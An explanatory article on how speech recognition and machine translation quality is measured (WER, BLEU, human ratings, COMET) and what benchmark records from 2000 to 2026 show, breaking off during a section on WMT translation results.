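# Two decades of progress in speech recognition and machine translation, and what benchmark trends say about its pace

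## How transcription and translation errors are counted

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a 1952 Bell Labs system that could recognise the ten digits from a single speaker, and its chapter *Machine Translation* dates the first public demonstration of a translation program to 1954. Researchers have scored both kinds of system on shared public tests since before 2000, so the two fields have some of the longest records of progress in AI.

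In 2000 the leading systems were statistical. They used large collections of examples to estimate how likely a sound was to belong to a word, or how likely a phrase in one language was to translate a phrase in another. Neural networks then replaced them, in speech from about 2012 and in translation a few years later. Whether systems improved faster after that change, and whether a curve of test scores can show it, both depend on what the scores count.

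### Training sets, test sets and neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers that each take the previous layer's output as input. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is meaningless. Training uses a collection of examples with known answers, called the training set, such as recordings with human transcripts. For each example, the training process measures how far the network's output is from the known answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. After very many repetitions, the network can transcribe recordings that were not in the training set. Statistical systems also had training sets, but engineers split the job into parts and designed each part separately, whereas a modern network can learn the whole job at once.

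Developers keep the test set out of training, because a system trained on it could score well by reproducing stored answers. Each recording or sentence in the test set comes with a reference, which is a human transcript or translation. Scoring compares the system's output with the reference, and the two fields do this very differently.

### Word error rate

For speech, a scoring program lines up the output with the reference and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. With $S$, $D$ and $I$ for the three counts and $N$ for the number of words in the reference, the word error rate is

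$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Lower is better. Suppose a speaker says "please send the blue folder to my sister on Friday" and the recogniser makes one error of each kind:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | please | send | the | blue | folder | to | my | sister | on | – | Friday |
| Output | please | send | the | new | folder | to | – | sister | on | a | Friday |
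| Error | | | | S | | | D | | | I | |

Three errors over ten reference words make a WER of 30%.

WER divides the number of errors by the number of words in the reference, and it can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of extra words. It is therefore not quite the percentage of words a system gets wrong, though it is often read that way. Jurafsky and Martin score a 13-word utterance from CallHome, a collection of telephone calls mostly between friends and relatives. The recogniser made six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions, for a WER of 10/13, or 76.9%. Four more inserted words would have raised the count to 14 errors and the WER to 108%.

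A more serious limitation is that WER counts every error equally. If the reference is "the doctor said the scan did not show a tumour", one recogniser might write "any tumour" for "a tumour", and another might write "now" for "not", which reverses the finding. Each makes one substitution in ten words, so both score 10%. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), which compares recognisers on speakers whose speech a motor disorder has impaired, includes real examples. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, produced "Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls" where the speaker had read out a sentence about "fleecy, woolen overalls", for a WER of 50%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, cut "The misguided souls have lost their way" down to "The soldiers have lost", for 57%. The first output keeps most of the meaning and the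 second loses it, but their scores differ by only seven points.

Researchers have long known that word error rate counts every word equally. Jurafsky and Martin write that the field broadly agrees that a word like "Tuesday" should count for more than a word like "of", but that it has been hard to agree on a replacement that works for every application. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2025) likewise find in *OpenWER* that no alternative has been widely adopted. Because the formula has not changed between 2000 and 2026, it is easier to compare results across those years.

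The rules for preparing the text are less stable than the formula. Before counting errors, scoring programs usually normalise both texts: they remove punctuation, ignore capitals, drop "uh" and "um", expand contractions and spell out numbers. Under these rules "he's nearly 93" matches "he is nearly ninety-three", but without them the differences count as several errors. Kuhn and Zimmermann scored one set of machine transcripts in 52 languages under three sets of rules. The average WER was 43.4%, 39.6% and 35.7%, with no change in the recognisers. Two WER figures on a trend line are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same normalisation rules. For English, at least, these rules are fairly mature.

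### BLEU

Counting edits against a reference works for speech because a recording has more or less one correct transcript, but it works less well for translation because a sentence can be translated correctly in many ways. In 2002, Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU, an inexpensive automatic score meant to allow for some of this variation. It measures how many short word sequences the output shares with one or more reference translations, and a higher score is better.

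The computation starts with n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the program calculates a precision $p_n$, the fraction of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts so that an n-gram counts as a match no more often than it occurs in a reference. Without clipping, an output of "the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "the". The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product.

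Precision alone would favour very short outputs, because a system could print only the words it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty. If $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

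The result lies between 0 and 1, though most papers multiply it by 100. In practice the program pools the n-gram counts over the whole test set before dividing, but one sentence is enough to see how the score behaves. Let the reference be "the company said on Monday that it would close two factories", and compare three outputs:

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
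| the firm announced on Monday that it would shut two plants | 7/11 | 4/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 1 | 0.38 |
| the company said on Monday that it would open two factories | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 5/8 | 1 | 0.74 |
| on Monday that it | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The first output is a good translation. The second means the opposite of the reference but scores almost twice as high. Every word sequence in the four-word fragment matches the reference, so it would score 1 without the brevity penalty.

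BLEU measures how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in one or more reference translations. It doesn't count mistakes, so a score of 40 does not mean that 60% of anything is wrong. Even a perfect translation can score below 100, because competent translators word the same sentence differently. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn print four human translations of one news sentence about a prisoner's transfer to Miami. One translator wrote "as he was led to the American plane" where another wrote "while being escorted to the plane". Scoring the second translation with the first as its only reference gives precisions of 13/18, 9/17, 6/16 and 4/15 for sequences of one to four words, a brevity penalty of 0.89, and a BLEU of about 40, although there is nothing wrong with either translation.

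Adding reference translations raises a BLEU score because it gives the output more word sequences to match. How the program splits text into words also affects the score. BLEU scores from different test sets are therefore not comparable, even for the same pair of languages.

BLEU can be unreliable for comparing systems built by different methods, which matters a lot for a record spanning a change of method. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues examined seven Arabic-to-English entries in the previous year's evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. Human judges ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine-made alternatives and editing the result, while the other six came from fully automatic systems of one statistical type. Among those six, BLEU scores correlated well with human adequacy scores ($R^2 = 0.87$),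 but including the seventh nearly eliminated the correlation ($R^2 = 0.14$). They then compared two statistical systems with Systran, an older program built on hand-written rules, and found that BLEU badly underrated Systran too.

Seven entries and one follow-up comparison are not much evidence, but twenty years later the textbook chapter still advises using overlap scores to compare versions of a single system and distrusting them between different architectures. Comparing statistical with neural translation is a comparison between different architectures. In both of the 2006 cases, BLEU was too low for the system unlike the rest, so if it mismeasured the gain from switching to neural translation, it seems more likely to have understated it, though this is a guess from two cases.

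### Human judgements of translation

Because BLEU is a stand-in for human judgment, the organisers of WMT, a yearly machine translation workshop that later became a conference, have always had people judge the outputs too. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) recounts the different methods they tried over a decade. In the first two years, annotators scored each sentence out of five for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the meaning survived). The organisers dropped this method because the scores were inconsistent between annotators.

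**Ranking** replaced it. An annotator orders five systems' outputs for the same sentence from best to worst, which yields ten pairwise comparisons. The task is simple, but the rankings only show how the systems compare with each other, so they would not change if every system improved by the same amount from one year to the next.

In **Direct Assessment**, which WMT planned to pilot in 2016, annotators rate one output at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. Some annotators are harsher than others, so evaluators commonly rescale each person's scores around that person's average. This makes comparisons within a year fairer, but it makes scores harder to compare across years because each average depends on which systems took part.

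**Marking error spans** is the most laborious method. The annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text, labels the error (as an omission or a mistranslation, for example) and grades its severity. The score is the sum of the penalties for these errors. The best-known scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), is the translation measure most similar to WER because it counts errors and gives a flawless output a score of zero. Unlike WER, it penalizes a reversed meaning more heavily than a clumsy preposition.

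### Learned metrics

Human judgement is slow and expensive, but by 2020 researchers had collected enough of it to train networks to predict it. *COMET* (2020), by Rei, Stewart and colleagues, introduced the metric of that name, built at the translation company Unbabel. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes how it works. A network pretrained on text in many languages converts the source sentence, the output and the reference into lists of numbers. A pooling step condenses each list into a single vector for the whole sentence, and a second network turns the vectors into a quality score. Training adjusts the system either to approximate human annotators' scores or to rank the better of two translations first.

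Such a metric can score "shut two plants" as a fair rendering of "close two factories", because sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Rei and colleagues reported that COMET agreed with human judgement more closely than any earlier metric on the 2019 WMT test data. However, a COMET score has no unit, nobody can recompute it by hand, unlike the examples above, and a version trained on different judgements gives different numbers for the same translation. Researchers can still use COMET to rescore any old outputs that survive, which puts systems from different years on one scale.

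### From scores to a curve

The best published result on a test at a given date is the best score anyone had reported by then. A benchmark curve plots this result over the years. The curve never gets worse, because a system that scores below the best result does not change it. A flat stretch can mean that progress stopped or only that nobody published results on that test.

The steps can also be very small. On a test of 20,000 words, a fall in WER from 5.1% to 5.0% means 20 fewer errors. Because one misheard word often causes errors in the words around it, those 20 errors may come from only a handful of independent events. Jurafsky and Martin describe the standard check, which compares two systems' error counts segment by segment and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. A new record can be added to the curve without this check, as long as its error rate is lower than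 the last one.

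## Speech recognition error rates from 2000 to 2026

Most of the record of error rates on conversational speech comes from one test. In 2000 NIST issued a set of recorded telephone calls in two parts: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. The Switchboard part has only about 21,400 words from 40 speakers. Researchers who quote a "Switchboard" error rate usually mean the rate on this part, although other tests use calls from the same collection. The lowest published error rate on this part fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 4.3% in 2021. By then, many groups had moved on to other tests.

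### Telephone speech in 2000

Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that a strong recogniser in 1995 had a 43% error rate on an earlier Switchboard test. In NIST's autumn 1997 evaluation, six groups had error rates between 35.1% and 42.5% on calls from a newer collection, Switchboard-II, according to ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University. Cambridge University then achieved 19.3% on the 2000 set. These tests used different calls, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 43% to 19.3% came from better recognisers and how much from easier calls.

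Cambridge's system was also well ahead of the others in 2000. NIST (2000) scored both parts of the test together and reported error rates of 25.4% for Cambridge, 29.0% for AT&T, 29.1% for BBN and 30.2% for SRI. (Given 19.3% on Switchboard, Cambridge's rate on CallHome must have been about 31%.) The curve therefore starts with an unusually strong system, and a later recogniser could beat a typical system of 2000 but still make more errors than Cambridge's.

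The leading recognisers of the time combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, describe a late and very elaborate example, which IBM built in 2004. Such a system works roughly like this:

1. A program cuts the recording into overlapping frames, usually one every hundredth of a second, and reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe its mix of frequencies.
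2. A pronunciation dictionary spells every word in phones, the basic sounds of the language, of which IBM used 45. Each phone has three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the frames and must infer the states from them.
3. For each state $s$, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) gives the probability density of a frame $x$:
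$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_m w_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$
Training on transcribed speech sets the weights $w_m$, the centres $\mu_m$ and the spreads $\Sigma_m$.
4. A language model estimates how likely each word is after the previous three, using counts from large collections of text.
5. A search program looks for the word sequence $W$ with the highest $p(X \mid W)\,P(W)$. Here $X$ is the whole series of frames, the first factor comes from the mixtures and the second from the language model.

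Engineers put much of their work into handling variation in how each phone sounds. The "t" in "tree" differs from the "t" in "top", so they gave each phone separate states for different neighbouring sounds. IBM's largest model used three phones of context on either side and had 21,500 states and 849,000 bell curves.

Voices vary too, so the system transcribed each call several times, using its error-filled first transcript to adapt to the speaker. On NIST's 2003 test set, the first pass had a WER of 28.0%. Two more passes, with adaptation and stronger models, lowered this to 17.4%, and a larger language model and a final choice among candidate words lowered it to 16.1%. A Gaussian-mixture system's error rate could therefore be 28% or 16% depending on which of these steps it used, which matters when comparing such systems with later neural networks.

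### The apparent standstill of the 2000s

NIST plotted the results of its evaluations on a single chart. The version in NIST's *Speech to Text* slide covers 1988 to 2003 and shows read speech, spontaneous speech, broadcasts and conversations separately. Its WER axis is logarithmic, so equal vertical drops represent equal percentage reductions. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a copy of an earlier version of the chart, includes the names of some tests, such as Resource Management and Switchboard.

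NIST later added newer results, but the telephone results end in the middle of the decade. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists telephone speech in 2002, 2003 and October 2004, and only meetings in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009. A trend in conversational speech that continues past 2004 therefore switches from telephone calls to meetings, which are a very different task for a recogniser. *Toward Domain-Independent Conversational Speech Recognition* (Kingsbury, Mangu and colleagues, 2003) reported an error rate of 32.0% for IBM's 2002 system on a mixture of voicemail, two-person conversations and meetings. The best system in NIST's 2003 evaluation had an error rate of 20.4% on telephone calls.

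The last telephone rounds were part of EARS, a programme run from 2002 to 2004 by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA wanted a fivefold cut in telephone error rates within five years, and much faster systems. To track progress, the organisers set aside a fixed "progress test" and kept its reference transcripts secret so nobody could tune a system to it. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) gives the targets and the first year's results, and *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) gives a result for the second year.

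| Year | Target WER | WER achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (starting point) | – | 27.8% |
| 2003 | 22.2% | 17.4% |
| 2004 | 15.6% | 13.5% |
| 2005 | 10.0% | no telephone evaluation |
| 2007 | 5.6% | no telephone evaluation |

The error rate on a fixed, secret test halved in two years, from 27.8% to 13.5%, using Gaussian mixtures and during the supposed standstill. The lowest error rate in 2004 may have been below 13.5%, because Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues claimed in *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription* that IBM had the best results on that year's progress data. But the 27.8% came from systems that BBN already had in 2002, so some of the first year's drop may only be the difference between BBN's older system and the best laboratory's.

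The EARS results are missing from most Switchboard curves because the teams reported them on newer test sets. A later paper allows a rough estimate of how the 2004 systems would have scored on the 2000 Switchboard set. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, worried that years of repeated testing had fitted their systems to the 2000 set, so they also ran their new networks on NIST's sets from 2002 to 2004, which nobody had used for more than a decade. One network had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard, 10.2% on the 2003 set and 10.1% on the 2004 set. Its error rate was thus about three points, or 40%, higher on the 2003 and 2004 sets than on Switchboard.

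IBM's 2004 system scored 16.1% and 15.2% on those two sets. If the sets were harder than Switchboard by a similar margin for this system, it would have scored between 11% and 13% on Switchboard. This estimate is crude. Of the 40 Switchboard test speakers, 36 also appear in the training data, and if neural networks benefit more from familiar voices than Gaussian mixtures do, the true figure would be higher. But even 15% would have been a large improvement on Cambridge's 19.3%.

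So speech recognition did improve from 2000 to 2004. Progress from 2005 to 2010 is harder to judge because NIST ran no telephone tests in those years. In their history of the field, Saon and colleagues go straight from 2004, which they call the height of Gaussian-mixture technology, to deep neural networks. They would presumably have mentioned a much better Gaussian result from the years between if they had known of one, so progress on telephone speech probably slowed. EARS had funded much of this work, and its end could easily have slowed the research as well as stopped the measurements.

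### Deep networks in place of Gaussian mixtures

The first successful neural recognisers for this task changed only the third step in the list above. The hidden states, the pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the search all stayed. In place of the Gaussian mixtures, engineers put a neural network with several layers. It takes a frame together with its neighbours, around ten frames in all, and outputs a probability for every state. The search needs the probability of the frame given the state, which follows from Bayes' rule:

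$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(s)}$$

The network supplies $p(s \mid x)$, and $p(s)$ is how common the state is in the training data. The remaining term $p(x)$ is the same for every state, so the search can omit it. Engineers still needed a Gaussian system to label each frame of the training data with its state, and IBM was still using one for this in 2015.

In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft cut the WER on Switchboard by about a third, from 23.6% with their Gaussian baseline to 16.1% with a deep network. Saon and colleagues credit Microsoft's work that year with making Switchboard the field's standard testbed.

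However, the baseline was weaker than the best system of 2000. Cambridge had reached 19.3% eleven years earlier, and the cut from that figure is 17%. There is no cut from the level estimated above for IBM's 2004 system. The baseline was weaker because Seide and his colleagues compared single-pass systems without speaker adaptation, and the IBM example shows that a Gaussian system could eliminate more than 40% of its errors between its first pass and its last. This comparison was sensible because it isolates the effect of the network. But the famous drop of a third is the difference between two simple systems, so it should not appear on a curve of best published results. People were reasonably impressed that a simple network system could beat Cambridge's elaborate one.

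By 2015, according to Saon and colleagues, several groups could "easily reach 12-14% WER" with much simpler systems than those of the EARS years. The best Gaussian system may already have reached about that rate in 2004. IBM's 10.4%, from 2014, is the first figure in the record that looks clearly lower, and 8.0% followed in 2015. If the 2004 estimate is roughly right, deep networks took about three years to lower the best error rate on this test, although they improved the typical system almost immediately.

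Saon and colleagues offer a conjecture about why the networks did better. A Gaussian system needs enough examples of each state to fit that state's own bell curves, and IBM had seen no benefit from going beyond about 10,000 states. In a network, all the states share the earlier layers, so training on common states can also improve recognition of rare ones. IBM's 2015 networks distinguished 32,000 states.

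### From 8.0% to 4.3%

After 2014 much of the improvement came from better language models and from running several systems at once. In IBM's 2015 paper, the best single acoustic network had a WER of 9.9%, and combining two networks of different designs reduced this to 9.3%. The remaining gains all came from the language model. A larger table of word-sequence counts reduced the WER to 8.8%, a model that grouped words into classes reduced it to 8.4%, and a neural network reduced it to 8.0%.

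Older language models predicted each word from only the few before it; one built on four-word sequences used the previous three. A recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a running summary, which can in principle hold everything said so far. Running it during the search took too much computation, so engineers used it for rescoring, in which an ordinary recogniser listed its best few hundred transcripts for each stretch of speech and the recurrent network re-ranked them.

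IBM reached 6.6% in 2016 and Microsoft announced 5.9% later that year. The February 2017 revision of Microsoft's paper, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, gives 5.8%. It also reports enough intermediate results to separate the two main ingredients:

| | Word-sequence counts | Recurrent language models |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional network | 8.6% | 6.6% |
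| Combination of many networks | 7.3% | 5.8% |

System combination aligns the candidate transcripts from different recognisers word by word and takes a weighted vote. This helps when the recognisers make different mistakes. Some of Microsoft's networks differed only in small settings, such as the number of states or the pronunciation dictionary, but combining them still reduced errors.

In early 2017, IBM reported an error rate of 5.5% using three acoustic networks and several neural language models. Microsoft reached 5.1% that August after adding another type of network and a language model that used the whole conversation up to that point. Both figures are close to the error rates the two companies measured for professional transcribers. The difference between 5.5% and 5.1% amounts to fewer than 90 words in the test.

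The error rate on CallHome fell over the same period, from about 31% in 2000 to 14.1% in 2015 and 10.3% in early 2017. It fell by two-thirds, and Switchboard's fell by a slightly larger proportion. Switchboard's familiar speakers may therefore explain some of its improvement, but not all of it.

The last part of the curve shows what a laboratory could achieve when computation and delay did not matter, and few of the systems behind it would have been practical as products. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, a critical essay from October 2017, points out that combining systems takes two to eight times as much computation for a small gain. The record systems also used networks that read each utterance backwards as well as forwards, so they could not start transcribing until the speaker had finished.

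IBM lowered the error rate to 4.3% in 2021, though its researchers acknowledged that most of the test speakers appear in the training data. The best published error rate fell by 0.8 points from August 2017 to that result, a difference of roughly 170 words in the test set.

### End-to-end models and LibriSpeech

Meanwhile, the structure of recognisers was changing again. An end-to-end model uses a single network to turn audio into text, with no phones, hidden states or pronunciation dictionary.

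One difficulty is that a recording has far more frames than its transcript has letters. In one solution, the network outputs a letter or a blank for every frame, and a rule merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so that "cc–aaa–t" becomes "cat". Training rewards every frame-by-frame sequence that reduces to the right transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins. Another solution splits the network into an encoder, which turns the audio into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one piece at a time. Before writing each piece, the decoder calculates which parts of the audio are relevant to it.

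In IBM's 2015 comparison, an early end-to-end system from Hannun and colleagues at Baidu had an error rate of 12.6% on Switchboard. This was level with good hybrid systems (those that kept the hidden states and used a network for step three) but well behind IBM's own system. Much of the later work on end-to-end models used LibriSpeech, a freely reusable collection of recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks aloud. It has a "clean" test set and a harder, noisier one labelled "other", each with a little over five hours of speech.

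*wer are we*, a public list of speech recognition records, shows how the two approaches compared there. A hybrid system from April 2018 had error rates of 3.2% on the clean set and 7.6% on the other. In April 2019 an encoder-decoder model reached 2.5% and 5.8% thanks to SpecAugment, a training technique that blanks out random strips of the audio so that the network learns to cope with missing information. Six months later a hybrid system without that technique scored 2.2% and 5.8%. The new architecture had matched the old one but not surpassed it, just as deep networks had at first only matched the best Gaussian systems.

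In late 2020, researchers at Google reported error rates of 1.4% and 2.6%, using a large network first trained on recordings without transcripts. This left very little room for improvement on the clean set. Adding these figures to the end of the Switchboard curve would wrongly suggest a sudden drop in errors, because the task was easier from the start. People reading a book aloud speak in complete sentences and rarely hesitate or interrupt themselves.

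### Web audio and the Open ASR Leaderboard

Until about 2020, most groups trained a recogniser for the kind of speech they planned to test it on. IBM's 2017 system, for example, was trained almost entirely on calls between strangers. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, an encoder-decoder model trained on audio from the web and the transcripts that came with it. These transcripts are often imperfect, but the recordings cover many languages, accents and recording conditions. OpenAI wanted a model that would work on new material without further training.

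A single test set is a poor match for such a model. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, averages over several. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and gives the standings at 27 March 2026, when it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations. Its main English ranking uses eight test sets of short recordings. These include both parts of LibriSpeech and recordings of meetings, company earnings calls, podcasts, TED talks and European Parliament speeches, but not Switchboard. The organisers run the open models themselves and apply the same normalisation to every output.

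Cohere's Transcribe led in March 2026 with an average WER of 5.42%, followed by Zoom's Scribe v1 at 5.47% and IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 at 5.52%. All of the top ten were at or below 6.05%. In six of them, the decoder, which writes the transcript, is a large language model already trained on a great deal of text. Whisper large v3, which OpenAI released in late 2023, had an average of 7.44%. The best average was about a quarter lower than Whisper's, although Whisper handles 99 languages and most of the leaders handle far fewer. Covering more languages seems to raise the error rate in English. When NVIDIA extended two of its models to 25 languages, their English error rates rose from 6.05% to 6.32% and from 6.50% to 7.15%.

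An average of 5.42% hides large differences between kinds of speech. NVIDIA reports that its Canary Qwen model, which was fourth with an average of 5.63%, has error rates of about 1.6% on clean LibriSpeech and 3.1% on the harder part, but around 10% on both meetings and earnings calls. The ranking of the systems also depends on the material. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led with 7.32%, although it was seventh on short ones, and the error rate of Cohere's model rose to 9.73%. Scribe v2 averaged 2.67% across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. This is lower than any system's English average, presumably because the tests in those languages use speech read aloud.

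The leaderboard started a new series, with different speech and different normalisation, so its 5.42% in 2026 does not mean that recognisers have got worse since the 4.3% of 2021.

WER also doesn't measure speed, which has improved enormously. In 2004 the BBN/LIMSI system needed more than 18 minutes to transcribe one minute of speech. In 2003 the best error rate achieved by Woodland's colleagues rose from 17.4% to 25.9% when their system had to keep up with the speaker. Cohere's Transcribe processes about 525 minutes of audio in one minute, but it runs on a modern graphics processor and handles many recordings at once, so the hardware accounts for a large part of the difference. A curve of best error rates doesn't show this gain in speed, and anyone who wanted live captions in 2004 would have had to accept far more errors than the record figures suggest.

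### The record by test

The table groups the results by test. For LibriSpeech it gives the clean and other sets in that order.

| Date | Test | System | Method | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Earlier Switchboard set | IBM | Gaussian mixtures | 43% |
| 1997 | Switchboard-II | Best of six groups | Mostly Gaussian mixtures | 35.1% |
| 2000 | Switchboard | Cambridge | Gaussian mixtures, several passes | 19.3% |
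| 2011 | Switchboard | Microsoft | Deep network, single pass | 16.1% |
| 2014 | Switchboard | IBM | Two types of deep network, trained jointly | 10.4% |
| 2015 | Switchboard | IBM | Combined networks, neural language model | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Switchboard | IBM | Combined networks, neural language model | 6.6% |
| 2016 | Switchboard | Microsoft | Many networks, recurrent language models | 5.9% (later 5.8%) |
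| Early 2017 | Switchboard | IBM | Three networks, several neural language models | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Switchboard | Microsoft | As in 2016, with conversation history | 5.1% |
| 2021 | Switchboard | IBM | End-to-end models | 4.3% |
| 2002 | EARS progress test | BBN | Gaussian mixtures | 27.8% |
| 2003 | EARS progress test | Best EARS team | Gaussian mixtures | 17.4% |
| 2004 | EARS progress test | BBN/LIMSI | Gaussian mixtures | 13.5% |
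| 2003 | NIST 2003 set | Best entry | Gaussian mixtures | 20.4% |
| 2004 | NIST 2003 set | IBM | Gaussian mixtures, several passes | 16.1% |
| 2004 | NIST 2004 set | IBM | Gaussian mixtures, several passes | 15.2% |
| April 2018 | LibriSpeech | CAPIO | Hybrid | 3.2% / 7.6% |
| April 2019 | LibriSpeech | SpecAugment | End-to-end | 2.5% / 5.8% |
| October 2019 | LibriSpeech | Multi-stream self-attention | Hybrid | 2.2% / 5.8% |
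| Late 2020 | LibriSpeech | Google | End-to-end, pretrained on untranscribed audio | 1.4% / 2.6% |
| March 2026 | Open ASR Leaderboard, short English | Cohere Transcribe | End-to-end | 5.42% (average) |
| March 2026 | Open ASR Leaderboard, long English | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Undisclosed | 7.32% (average) |

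## Machine translation quality from 2000 to 2026

Machine translation has no long-running fixed test like Switchboard in speech recognition. NIST ran translation tests from 2001, and WMT has run them since 2006, but both introduced new texts almost every year. This keeps developers from training on the answers, but it also means that scores from different years aren't directly comparable, so the record consists of several short series. There are no BLEU scores for 2000 and 2001 because the metric dates from 2002.

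### Which scores belong on one line

Changing the test texts can shift BLEU scores more than years of research do. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) ran the same system on the WMT test sets of 2007 and 2012. Its average BLEU score across seven language pairs was 41.5 on the 2007 set and 30.0 on the 2012 set. For Czech to English, the score fell from 52.3 to 25.0.

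Scores also depend on the number of reference translations. NIST supplied four independent references with its 2009 tests, while WMT usually supplies one, so a NIST score in the 40s and a WMT score in the 20s may come from equally good systems.

Two scoring programs can give different scores for the same output and references. When there are several references, programs may differ in which one they use to set the length $r$ in the brevity penalty. NIST (2009) switched from the shortest reference to the one closest in length to the output. If the output has 23 words and the references have 20 and 25, the old rule sets $r$ to 20 and applies no penalty, while the new rule sets $r$ to 25 and applies a penalty of $e^{1-25/23} = 0.92$, which lowers the score by 8%.

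Tokenization, the splitting of text into words and punctuation marks, also affects BLEU scores. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le noticed that the best English-French entry in that year's WMT scored 37.0 with the script most neural researchers used, but 35.8 on WMT's own results page. In 2018, Matt Post measured differences of up to 1.8 points between common settings, which is more than the improvement in many claimed records. He released sacreBLEU, a program that fixes the tokenization and prints the settings.

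Two BLEU scores belong on the same trend line only if they were computed with the same test sentences, translation direction, references, scoring program and settings. Human ratings are comparable only if the same group of annotators rated translations of the same texts under the same instructions. Few results from different years meet these conditions.

### Phrase-based systems and NIST's progress test

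Most of the leading systems of the 2000s were phrase-based. A phrase-based system works roughly like this:

1. A program takes a large collection of sentences with their translations, such as parliamentary proceedings, and estimates which words correspond.
2. From these links it extracts pairs of short word sequences ("phrases", though they need not be grammatical ones) and counts how often each translates the other.
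3. To translate a new sentence, a search program cuts it into phrases, looks up candidate translations and tries them in different orders.
4. It gives each candidate sentence $e$ for the source sentence $f$ a weighted sum of scores,
$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, h_i(e, f)$$
where the $h_i$ include the phrase probabilities, a penalty for reordering, and a language model that rates how natural the output is.

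Developers typically chose the weights $\lambda_i$ to maximise BLEU on a set of practice sentences. BLEU was also used to evaluate the finished systems, which is one reason to want human ratings too.

In 2008, because its test sets changed between evaluations, NIST gave participants a second set of texts, the progress test, alongside the regular one. It told them their scores but held back publication so that later evaluations could report scores from year to year (NIST, 2008). The same organisations translated the same texts again in 2009. According to NIST's *OpenMT09 EvalPlan*, the texts dated from July 2007, and developers could not use any material from that month. NIST also rescored the 2008 output with the new brevity penalty.

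| Direction | Organisation | 2008 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | BBN | 41.86* | 43.79 | +1.93 |
| | ISI / Language Weaver | 40.30* | 42.96 | +2.66 |
| | SRI | 40.11* | 40.87 | +0.76 |
| | UPC | 29.56 | 33.03 | +3.47 |
| | AppTek | 41.95 | 39.55 | −2.40 |
| Chinese to English | ISI / Language Weaver | 29.90* | 32.25 | +2.35 |
| | BBN | 30.55* | 31.53 | +0.98 |
| | NRC | 24.80 | 28.11 | +3.31 |
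| | SRI | 26.17* | 27.90 | +1.73 |
| | UMD | 24.56 | 25.00 | +0.44 |

Nine of the ten scores rose, and the average change was 1.5 points. The average was 1.9 points on web text and 1.2 on newswire. An asterisk marks a 2008 entry that combined the output of several systems. In 2009 NIST moved combinations into a separate track, so those organisations seem to have beaten their own combined output with a single system. The table therefore probably understates their progress. These scores are good evidence that phrase-based translation was improving at the time, but they cover one year and two translation directions.

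### The best WMT systems of 2007 and 2012

Graham and her colleagues wanted people to compare systems over a longer period. They couldn't use WMT's own human evaluation, because its annotators ranked systems only against others from the same year. So they recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate the best WMT entry of each year on a scale from 0 to 100.

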